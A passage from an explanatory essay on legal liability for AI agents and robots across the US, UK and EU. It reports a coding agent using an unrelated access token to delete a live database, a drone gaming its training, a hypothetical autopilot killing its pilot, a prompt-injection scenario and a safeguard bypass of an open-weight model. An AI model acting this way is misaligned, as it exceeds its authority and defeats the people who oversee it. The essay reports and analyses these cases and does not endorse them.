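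An attacker who hijacks an agent by logging in with a stolen password commits an ordinary computer offence. But he may not need to log in if he can hide instructions on his own web page that make the agent email him the agency's customer list when it reads them. The CFAA also punishes people who send harmful commands to a computer, but the prosecutor must prove that the attacker intended to cause damage, and copying a list may not cause any. Fraud or trade secret charges might fit better.

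Trespass to chattels is available for all three, at least in theory. *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) shows its limits. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 of the company's employees, and Intel spent staff time trying to block them. The California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that this was not trespass to chattels, because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. The lost staff time did not count as an injury to the machines. A rival who floods the travel agency's agent with requests until the server slows down would therefore commit the tort. A rival who sends one deceptive message that gets the agent to refund the wrong customer probably would not, since the server works as well as before.

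### Britain's further category of property

English law traditionally divided personal property into things in possession, such as a bicycle, and things in action, such as a debt, which the owner can enforce only by suing. Crypto-tokens fit neither description well. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, therefore recommended legislation confirming that a third category could exist, for crypto-tokens "and potentially other assets" (Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*).

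The UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* has one operative sentence, which provides that a thing is "not prevented from being the object of personal property rights" merely because it belongs to neither traditional category. The Act applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It does not list anything that qualifies, so judges will decide what does. Several had treated crypto-tokens as property before the Act passed.

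AI agents are weak candidates for property. According to Mishcon de Reya's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2026), the tests for property in English law are whether a thing is identifiable, transferable, reasonably permanent, under someone's exclusive control and rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it prevents another's. Any cryptocurrency the agent holds is the strongest candidate. A bitcoin, for example, is rivalrous because its owner can spend it only once. The agent's model weights fail that test because a thousand people can run identical copies. Its stored memory looks much like a database, and in 2014 the Court of Appeal ruled that a company could not possess a customer database and withhold it until the company was paid. A single running copy of the agent is more like an object, since only one person may control it, but it can vanish when the server restarts.

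Even if a court accepted an agent as property, its owner would not automatically gain the remedies that a robot's owner has. In 2007 the House of Lords confined conversion to tangible things, and the Act does not change that. Property status would help most if the company holding the agent went bankrupt, because the owner could argue that the agent was not available to pay the company's creditors.

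### Losing money to an agent

Perez could show a court her spinal fracture, but someone harmed by an AI agent has often lost only money. Negligence law seldom compensates strangers for purely financial loss, because courts worry that one careless act could lead to unlimited claims. People who have a contract with the agent's operator can sue for breach, but an agent may deal with many people who have no such contract.

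One exception covers people who rely on a careless statement. Jake Moffatt used it against Air Canada after his grandmother died in 2022. The airline's website chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's statements.

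The decision binds no other court, but judges elsewhere seem to think the same way. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling of June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google argued that users could check the answers themselves. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

Both companies had published the words under their own names. The result is harder to predict when an agent's mistake is an action, such as cancelling an order, because the victim may not have relied on any statement.

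### Product or service?

Under strict product liability, a victim would not have to prove carelessness, but an influential American summary of the law defines a product as "tangible personal property". Software companies argue that they provide a service, or only information, as the publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia did. Victims reply that companies sell software in standard form to millions of people, so the reasons for holding manufacturers liable apply to software companies too.

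*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known test of this dispute. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 following months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or words the chatbots expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

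Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will review the ruling. Conway's distinction between design and content may work better for agents that act than for chatbots like Setzer's, which only talked. A missing confirmation step before an agent spends $10,000 is easily described as a design fault, but design is harder to separate from content when the complaint is that a chatbot gave bad advice.

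The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, would classify AI systems as products by statute, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists four grounds on which people could sue developers: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise and a product that was dangerous when sold. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

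The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. It gained more sponsors in March 2026, but WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act* listed no later committee action as of mid-2026. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a newer proposal, the CLAIM Act. Its sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, wants to make it easier for third parties to sue the companies that develop AI.

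### An agent that is not an agent

Agency law binds a principal to contracts that its agent makes with authority, and it makes employers pay for torts that their employees commit at work. These rules don't cover AI agents, because a legal agent must be a person. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard American summary of this law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it.

This seldom causes trouble for contracts. Almost every US state has a statute that lets software form a contract even if no human looked at the deal, so the travel agency has to pay for the hotel rooms its agent books. Whether it has to pay for the agent's mistakes is less certain. If a human employee orders 400 rooms instead of four, a court asks whether the hotel reasonably believed that he had authority. Courts have not settled how to apply that test to software, which nobody has authorised in the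 same sense.

For torts, treating the agent as a tool leaves the same gap in vicarious liability as it does for robots.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied the tool approach to an AI shopping agent. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can find and buy products on Amazon for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed on the site, and sued under the CFAA when they continued to access it. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

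The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court reasoned that "whoever" means a person, and that the assistant, "however advanced", is a tool. Since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, it was the user who had accessed the site. The court therefore lifted an order barring the assistant from Amazon. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left this ruling in place on 10 September.

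The ruling is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the court wrote, and the result might differ for an agent that contacts Amazon directly from its maker's servers. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray mention trespass to chattels as another possible claim, but under *Hamidi* Amazon would have to show that the assistant impaired its servers, and a few shopping sessions are unlikely to do that.

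The tool approach also makes the user an obvious person to blame when the agent goes somewhere forbidden, because it treats the user as the one who enters a website. The judges cited the risk of exposing ordinary users to criminal liability as a reason to read the statute narrowly.

### California removes one excuse

Air Canada's argument would now fail in California. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. Some developers had tried that defence, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis lists labour unions as supporters of the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, as opponents.

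The law removes a defence but does not create a new right to sue, so a victim must still prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong. The text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, also preserves arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company can't argue that its agent acted by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the agent did. In many cases these will be nearly the same argument, so Calo's problem of emergent behaviour remains.

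Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts examine an AI agent for evidence of human fault. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material the user never mentioned. None of the agents can be a defendant, and the user and developer can both say that they did not intend or foresee the copying. Under the proposal, the agent's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care.

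The test of safety features is the most convincing of the three because a company chooses those features. An agent's ability to predict consequences is weaker evidence, since an agent might correctly predict a harm that nobody at the company thought of.

### A deleted database

In April 2026 a coding agent was working on a test system at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent ran into a problem with its login credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database.

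Suppose something similar happens at a company that keeps appointment books for dental clinics. An engineer tells an agent to fix a login fault in the test system. The agent finds a password with broad access in an old file and uses it to delete the live database and its backups. One clinic loses three months of appointments and $60,000 in income.

The clinic's best claim is against the software company for breach of contract. Leaving such a password in an old file and keeping the backups within its reach look careless, even though the engineer's instruction was ordinary. But the contract probably limits damages to a year's fees, say $3,000. American courts usually enforce these limits between businesses, though many make an exception for gross negligence. An English court would ask whether a limit in the company's standard terms was reasonable.

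The clinic has no contract with the agent's maker. It could argue that the agent was defective because it did not require confirmation before an irreversible deletion. That is a good argument, since the safer design is inexpensive. The clinic would first have to persuade the court that the agent is a product, and then that the clinic has lost property as well as money. American courts have disagreed about whether erasing data is property damage, mostly in insurance disputes.

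In California, neither company could blame the agent's autonomy. The maker would point to the password and the backups, the software company would point to the missing confirmation step, and a jury might divide the fault between them. The AI LEAD Act might not help the clinic either. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* summarises it as letting individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue, which seems to leave out companies.

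In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive treats destroyed data as damage, but only for individuals who did not use the data for professional purposes. A family could therefore have a claim if an agent wiped its photographs, but a clinic would not have one for its own data.

The clinic may well end up with $3,000. Treating the agent as a legal person would not help the clinic much, because the same contract and the same rule on financial loss would apply if a human contractor had deleted the database.

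### When nobody can find the operator

Now suppose the agent that broke into the database and erased it belonged to a stranger, who had downloaded a model's weights and run the model on a server rented with cryptocurrency. The company that published the weights may not know that this copy exists, whereas a company that runs a model for its customers has account records and can cut off a dangerous user.

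The clinic can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the hosting company to hand over its records. This may work if the operator used a real name, a bank card or a home internet connection. It fails if the server was a hacked computer, or if the host is in a country that ignores such orders.

Property law offers a second route if the agent holds money. Courts can decide who is entitled to a thing even when its owner is unknown. Alexander and colleagues cite *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) and stress that suing over the wine does not mean holding it responsible for anything. English judges have frozen cryptocurrency held by unknown people, and the 2025 Act gives those orders a firmer legal basis. But the clinic can be paid from a frozen wallet only if an exchange holds the tokens or somebody surrenders the key.

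That leaves the company that released the weights, but rules aimed at commercial sellers fit it poorly if it gave them away. The company can also argue that the unknown operator's crime was the real cause, or that the operator had removed its safeguards. According to PolicyRisk, the AI LEAD Act would limit strict liability where the deployer had made a major unauthorised change to the system. California's law would stop the company from blaming the agent, but not from blaming the operator.

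Two proposals from autumn 2026 would put more pressure on developers. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Under the bill, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had failed to take reasonable precautions, according to a Taiwanese report (葉, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, 2026).

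Reasonable precautions are hard to define for weights that anyone can alter. According to the same report, the security company Mindgard got around the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. If safeguards are that easy to defeat, the only effective precaution may be not to publish a model that is good at hacking. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and dozens of other companies have asked policymakers not to ban open weights, which they argue strengthen defences and make AI more transparent. Strict liability might have much the same effect as a ban, because a developer that gives its model away earns little from it to pay damages for a stranger's crimes.

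Some reformers would place duties on the agent itself, but this would help the clinic only if the agent had money or insurance that a court could reach.

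## Can anyone be punished when a robot does harm?

In Chandler, Arizona, a DoorDash delivery robot called Dot rolled into a police operation to get a suspect out of a house. Officers repeatedly ordered it to leave, but it stayed while they set off a stun grenade. Eventually they contacted DoorDash, and a technician took the robot away on a truck. Moritz, in *DoorDash Food Delivery Robot Refuses to Leave SWAT Scene*, quotes the company as saying that the robot had "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting.

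Police could not have charged Dot with anything, but they could have arrested a human who ignored those orders, as police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin when she refused to step out of a robot's way.

### Why a robot commits no crime

Criminal statutes apply to persons, including companies. A robot is a thing, so prosecutors cannot charge Dot. Making Dot a legal person would not be enough to make it guilty, because most offences also require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as knowledge or intent, which courts do not attribute to machines. Arizona's obstruction statute, which Moritz quotes, punishes a person who "knowingly" tries to keep information about a crime from the authorities by bribery, misrepresentation, intimidation or force. Even if Dot's sensors registered the officers' voices, no court would conclude that Dot knew it was obstructing them. A man who merely stood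 there would not violate this statute either, because he would have used none of the listed means. Prosecutors would more likely charge him with disobeying a lawful order.

Speeding and many other minor offences require no guilty mind, so when a driverless car speeds, the only obstacle to prosecution may be the lack of a person to charge.

### Using a robot to commit a crime

Prosecutors have little difficulty when someone deliberately uses a robot to do harm. If a friend of the suspect had programmed Dot to get in the officers' way, prosecutors would have to prove what the friend knew and intended, not what Dot did. Criminal law has long treated an adult who sends a six-year-old to steal as the thief. The reasoning is even simpler for a robot, because it is a tool, like a crowbar.

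Punishing someone is harder when the human gives a vague instruction and the machine fills in the details. Reason's *Roombas in the Big House?* describes a shopping program that two Swiss artists sent to a darknet market with a weekly budget of $100 in bitcoin. Its purchases included ten ecstasy pills. The article suggests that if the artists were not liable, only the bot was left to blame.

But the artists knew that the market sold drugs and let the program buy there anyway. Under Swiss law, a person intends an offence if they recognise that it may result from their actions and accept this, so a court could have convicted the artists without a new theory of machine guilt. Prosecutors seized the bot and its purchases in January 2015. A few months later they dropped the case, partly because they accepted that the exhibition served public debate. They returned everything except the pills.

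### The human who should have been watching

Most deaths involving robots are accidents, so prosecutors have to rely on recklessness or criminal negligence. A reckless person knows about a serious risk and takes it without justification. A criminally negligent person fails to notice such a risk, but the failure has to be a gross departure from reasonable care, much worse than the carelessness that is enough for liability in tort.

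On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling her bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else, and did not register that she was moving into its path. Uber had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene.

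Authorities said Vasquez had been streaming a television show on a phone and looking down. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat and she was looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on her work phone. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed it, a court could reclassify the conviction as a misdemeanour. Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness but not proof that the defendant caused a death, so the plea did not settle how far Vasquez was responsible for Herzberg's death.

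Federal accident investigators considered Vasquez's inattention the main cause. They also blamed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers, the state's weak supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors had already declined to charge Uber. Vasquez's lawyer argued that a death was inevitable once Uber put her in the car without a second employee.

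Kevin Aziz Riad was at the wheel of his Tesla in December 2019 when it left a freeway near Los Angeles with Autopilot engaged, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, according to Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023). He had faced more than seven years in prison. CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail* lists his sentence as two years' probation, 90 days of house arrest, 31 days of work service, 100 hours of community service and a "hospital and morgue program". The judge later ordered him to pay about $23,000 in restitution.

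The case was probably the first American felony prosecution of a driver using a partly automated driving system. According to The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023), experts took the charges as a warning to drivers not to rely on such systems. On the day of the restitution hearing, however, Tesla recalled more than two million cars because the system meant to keep drivers attentive was defective. A lawyer for one victim's family said limiting Autopilot to controlled-access highways would probably have prevented the crash.

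The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls people in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, even if they had little control over it. The phrase fits Vasquez better than Riad, who was legally the driver of his own car and could have braked at any time. But neither was blameless, since each had one essential task and failed at it.

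The weakness of these prosecutions is that they deter only the machine's operator. People find it hard to keep watching a machine that rarely needs them, and the threat of prison does little to change that, whereas Uber could have put a second employee in the car. If a robotaxi has nobody in the driving seat, prosecutors may not even have an operator like Vasquez to charge.

### Charging the company

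In some countries, a company can be convicted of a crime. In 2020 the Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire. Under US federal law, a company is generally guilty if an employee commits an offence in the course of the job, at least partly to benefit the company. German courts cannot convict companies, but authorities can impose administrative fines on them, usually because a manager broke the law or failed to supervise others.

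These rules depend on something a human being did. If a robot causes a death and no employee committed an offence, prosecutors have nothing to attribute to the company under the American rule. Vicarious liability has the same gap, because the robot is not an employee.

English law comes closer to judging the organisation itself. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty if the way it managed its activities caused a death and amounted to a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management played a substantial part in that breach. Prosecutors do not have to convict any individual manager. In a case like Tempe, a jury could therefore consider the missing second employee, the disabled brakes and the poor supervision together. An ordinary programming mistake would not be enough, because the jury would still have to find the management grossly at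 fault.

Cruise, a robotaxi company, faced a criminal case over a lie, not over a pedestrian's injuries. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw the pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car's detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

The next day, Cruise filed a report that left out the dragging with the federal road safety regulator. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, employees had tried to show officials a video of the crash that morning, but technical problems prevented the relevant part from playing. They sent the video that day, but Cruise did not correct the report, and another report ten days after the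 crash also left out the dragging.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. In return, prosecutors deferred the case for three years, but could resume it if Cruise broke the agreement.

This charge was much easier to bring than one for the injury, because the people who wrote the report knew what had happened, whereas nobody at Cruise had decided to drag a woman along a street. To prosecute the company for her injuries, the state would have had to show that employees were reckless or grossly negligent when they designed, tested or released the software. The case gives companies a strong reason to tell regulators the truth after a crash, but a weaker reason to prevent crashes.

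### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that the makers and users of a machine that changes its behaviour by learning may be unable to predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to blame them, and that the machine cannot properly be blamed either.

In *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016), the criminal lawyers Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend consider who can be punished when a self-driving car does harm. They rule out punishing the car, since it cannot think of itself as morally responsible or understand what punishment is for. They add that anyone who releases a self-teaching robot among people can foresee that it might get out of control. That alone could make the release negligent, in which case someone could almost always be punished. But because robots bring benefits, including fewer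 road deaths if automated driving works, they would convict only those who fail to take reasonable measures to control the risk.

Hörnle reaches a similar view in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*. She thinks it might be reasonable to treat people who expose others to an unpredictable robot as criminally negligent when such robots first appear, but she doubts that this is a good long-term solution and would prefer strict licensing criteria. She also warns against expecting much from criminal law, because courts that decide one case at a time are poorly suited to balancing a technology's benefits against its dangers.

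On this view, legislatures partly choose to leave the gap open. They could close it by punishing everyone who puts an unpredictable machine on the street, but they want some of those machines. Similarly, criminal law punishes nobody when a well-maintained lift fails for a reason no engineer could have found. The philosopher John Danaher fears a slightly different problem, a "retribution gap", in which people demand that somebody suffer for a death, find no suitable culprit, and turn on a scapegoat or lose faith in the law.

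The gap is more worrying when a machine does something that would be a serious crime if a human did it on purpose. Suppose a bank tells an AI agent to make money on the stock market, and the agent learns to place thousands of orders and cancel them before anyone can accept, which moves prices in its favour. A human trader who did this could go to prison. The bank keeps the profit, but if no employee intended or suspected the manipulation, prosecutors may be unable to prove a crime. Weigend later examined corporate criminal liability as a way to address such gaps. Recovering the profit and fining the bank regardless of intent would remove most of the temptation.

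### Penalties that need no guilty mind

Regulators can impose penalties of this kind without deciding what a machine knew. California has started with traffic offences. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped an empty Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told the Miami Herald that this was a "gap in how moving violations are handled".

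The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) addressed the problem, and the state approved detailed rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that police can issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the system took effect on 1 July. The DMV investigates each notice and decides what the company has to fix. If the company can't do so, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

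A notice does not convict the company of anything or automatically penalize it, but it may work better than a ticket. A fine of a few hundred dollars would not matter to Waymo, while losing its permit would stop its business in the state. One software change can also correct every car in the fleet, whereas ticketing one human driver does not change how others drive. The drawback is that a notice's effect depends on how willing the DMV is to use its powers against a popular service.

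The company pays the new penalties for obstructing emergency responders under Senate Bill 1246. In its analysis of an earlier version, the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that violations would bring civil penalties but would not be crimes. The money goes to local jurisdictions, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office. The office says companies must also be able to disable a car, manually or remotely, when a first responder asks. A similar rule for delivery robots would have helped the officers in Chandler more than a power to charge Dot. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a US licence, which makes it easier for the state to find any who are at fault.

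Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for the driving from the person in the car to a company. The Act uses the term "user-in-charge" for someone who sits where she could take control but isn't driving. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, she is not guilty of offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. She is still responsible for things such as insurance, and she must take over if the car gives a proper signal to do so.

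An "authorised self-driving entity", normally the maker or software developer, is responsible for the driving instead. The Act sets the safety standard at or above that of careful and competent human drivers. If a car falls short of the requirements, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The regulator does not have to prove that anyone had a guilty mind. A licensed operator has duties for cars that travel with nobody in charge. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

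The protection covers only systems that are safe without a human watching them. It would not have helped Riad, because Autopilot required his constant attention and he would therefore still have been the legal driver. A company therefore cannot market a feature as self-driving and then blame the user for failing to supervise it. The Act also makes it an offence to advertise a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

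Criminal law still applies to the people in these companies if they deceive the regulator. It is an offence to give false safety information or withhold safety information, and the penalties are heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. In a case like Cruise's, a British prosecutor could therefore link the lie to later injuries, but not to any that happened before it.

### The case for punishing the machine

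Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli law professor, argues that criminal law could also convict the machine. In a 2010 article he set out three models of liability, which he thought courts could combine:

- **Perpetration through another.** The machine is an innocent instrument, like the child sent to steal, and the programmer or user who exploits it is guilty.
- **Natural and probable consequence.** The programmer or user did not intend the offence but should have foreseen it as a likely result of what the machine was doing. Hallevy imagines an autopilot that is programmed to protect its mission and kills the human pilot who tries to turn back.
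- **Direct liability.** The machine itself is guilty if it carries out the prohibited act and has the mental state that the offence requires.

The first two models make a human the defendant and mostly restate existing law. The third depends on how Hallevy defines mental states. He treats knowledge as receiving information through sensors and processing it, and intent as having a goal and acting to achieve it. He does not think the machine needs a sense of right and wrong. According to Reason, he compares it to a company, which also has no feelings but can be convicted, and which has some rights in return. A court could "rehabilitate" a robot by reprogramming it, or prevent further crimes by locking it up or disabling it. In the 2010 article he also suggests that a malfunction might serve as a defence similar to insanity.

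Defining knowledge and intent so broadly would make too many things guilty. A thermostat measures the temperature and acts to reach a target, but nobody would call it culpable if a pensioner froze. The comparison with companies is also weaker than it looks, because a fine on a company works by taking money from managers and shareholders, who can change how the company behaves. Reprogramming a robot may well be sensible, but the maker or a regulator can do that without a trial.

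In *Robot Criminals* (2019), Ying Hu would hold a robot criminally liable only if it could make moral decisions, act on them and communicate its reasons. Calling such a robot a criminal would publicly condemn what it did and might ease its victims' distress. Holding it liable could also help identify culpable humans, who would remain liable for their own part. Hu argues that the robot's liability would not duplicate theirs, since sometimes no human is sufficiently at fault to be held liable.

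A robot can more easily appear to meet her requirement that it give reasons than when she wrote, because language models can now produce fluent explanations of their actions. Those explanations may not describe what caused the action, so a court would need a way to check them before treating them as evidence of a moral decision.

Hu's argument about victims depends partly on whether people want machines punished. Gabriel Lima and colleagues tested this in two studies with 3,559 participants, reported in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021). Participants wanted to punish automated agents that caused harm, even though they did not attribute mental states to them. However, they did not think punishment would deter the agents or give them what they deserved. They were also unwilling to let such agents own assets or be physically independent, so the agents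 would have no assets to confiscate or liberty to take away. The results support Danaher's fear that people will want somebody to blame, but give little reason to think that convicting a robot would satisfy them.

### Why not punish it?

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professors Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch take the case for punishing AI seriously before rejecting it. They focus on "Hard AI Crime", their term for cases where a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and prosecutors can find no human who is criminally responsible.

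They do not think a robot's lack of a guilty mind is a decisive objection to punishing it. The law already attributes employees' mental states to companies, and it could attribute a human's mental state to a machine or create strict liability offences for machines. Punishment could also encourage safer design, even though robots do not fear it. If courts destroyed harmful robots, owners would lose valuable equipment, so developers would have an incentive to make safer ones. A conviction could also express society's condemnation.

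They object that punishing a machine would add too little to justify the problems it would cause. Legislatures would have to rewrite basic parts of criminal law, and a machine treated as a criminal defendant might begin to acquire other legal rights, a process they call "rights creep". They would instead make modest changes to the offences that apply to people, and perhaps expand civil liability. For example, the law could require a named person to take responsibility for an AI system before anyone uses it.

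This seems right. The deterrent effect they describe works entirely through the owner's money, which a fine can take directly. Condemning the machine could even help a careless company, which might present the robot's conviction as the end of the matter. The remaining argument is that victims deserve to hear an official say that what happened to them was wrong. A public inquiry or a finding against the company can also provide that, and can explain what went wrong.

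### Court orders and seizures

Courts can also order people to stop doing harmful things and jail those who refuse. In *Remedies for Robots* (2019), Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey consider what such an order would mean for a machine. A person told to drive carefully near a school understands roughly what the judge wants, but a robot can comply only if somebody translates the order into code. Small errors in the translation can produce absurd results.

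They illustrate the problem with a drone that engineers were training to fly to the centre of a circle. It did well at first, but then began flying out of the circle whenever it was near the edge. It had learned that leaving was the quickest way to the middle, because each time it left, the engineers switched it off and carried it back inside to start again. Similarly, a judge who ordered that a robotaxi never hit a pedestrian might get a car that never moved, or one that avoided every neighbourhood where people walk.

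In practice, the order has to go to the company that controls the software, and the judge may need engineers to help word it. Lemley and Casey also discuss permanently shutting a robot down, the equivalent of a death penalty. That would remove one dangerous machine, but if a thousand other robots share the faulty software, almost all of the danger would remain.

Police can also seize the machine, as they did in Cologne in October 2026. Knauth (2026), in *Ermittlungen in Köln*, reports that a robot approached a 16-year-old girl from behind as she stood with two friends outside a fast-food restaurant on the night before Sunday 11 October. According to Kronen Zeitung's *Sexueller Übergriff mit Roboter schockiert Köln* (2026), police said the robot, about 1.2 metres tall, touched her buttocks and made thrusting movements. Its 16-year-old owner and a 19-year-old companion allegedly streamed the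 incident live. Officers also seized two phones.

Police treated the young men as suspects but had not charged them by 13 October, according to ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026). A police spokesman called the case "new territory for us". The suspected offence is insult on a sexual basis, and the case depends largely on whether anyone steered the robot. Knauth writes that one of the streamers said the robot had dodged a man and walked into a young woman by accident. Longer videos show it performing sexual movements after the collision. The manufacturer advertises that the robot acts independently, but also that users can teach it movements by demonstrating them.

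Live steering would be the clearest proof of intent, but a court may not need it. If the young men taught the robot those movements and sent it towards women expecting it to perform them, they still used it as an instrument. If the robot bumped into the girl by accident, the contact itself would not be an insult, because German law punishes only intentional insults. Euronews' *Kölner Roboter-Fall* (2026) reports that criminal lawyers and ethicists agree that the machine is not to blame.

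German police can seize the robot without blaming it, because they can take any object that may be important as evidence, and the robot's memory may show who controlled it. If a court convicts the owner of an intentional offence, it can confiscate the robot as the means he used. It can also confiscate an object that is likely to serve further unlawful acts, even if the offender was not culpable or the object belongs to somebody else. In Cologne the robot is evidence and property, like the two phones, whereas English courts once forfeited objects that had killed people.

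## When has the law treated a thing as partly a person?

Until 1846, an object that killed someone in England was called a deodand, and its owner had to give it up or pay its value. Courts have also heard suits against ships, and Roman law let enslaved people run businesses with their owners' money. German law states that animals are not things, and some American states give delivery robots the rights of pedestrians. A legal system can evidently assign rights, duties and capacities separately, without deciding that something is a person.

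### Deodands

Legal History Miscellany's *Carts, Ships, and Trains* (2020) explains that a deodand could be an animal or an inanimate object. After a sudden death, an inquest jury decided what had caused it and valued the object. The owner did not have to be at fault. If a murderer used somebody else's sword, its owner still lost it.

The deodand's original purpose was religious. Hansard records a speaker telling the House of Lords in February 1845 that the money had once paid for masses for the soul of the victim, who had died unprepared. A church bell that fell and killed someone was exempt because the Church had consecrated it. By the nineteenth century, the practice could look pointless. Crimes of the Centuries' *Deodands* (2020) describes an inquest in Maryport that set a deodand of ten shillings on an old gun that had exploded in December 1843 and killed its owner, John Nelson.

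Inquest juries, angry about railway deaths, began to use deodands to penalise the railway companies, according to Wikipedia's *Fatal Accidents Act 1846*. English law at the time did not let a family sue the person who had wrongfully killed a relative, according to the preamble to vLex's *Fatal Accidents Act 1846*. A railway company therefore owed nothing to the family of a passenger it killed, though it might have to compensate a passenger it injured. Some juries set the deodand at £2,000, according to Crimes of the Centuries. The companies often appealed and sometimes won on technicalities.

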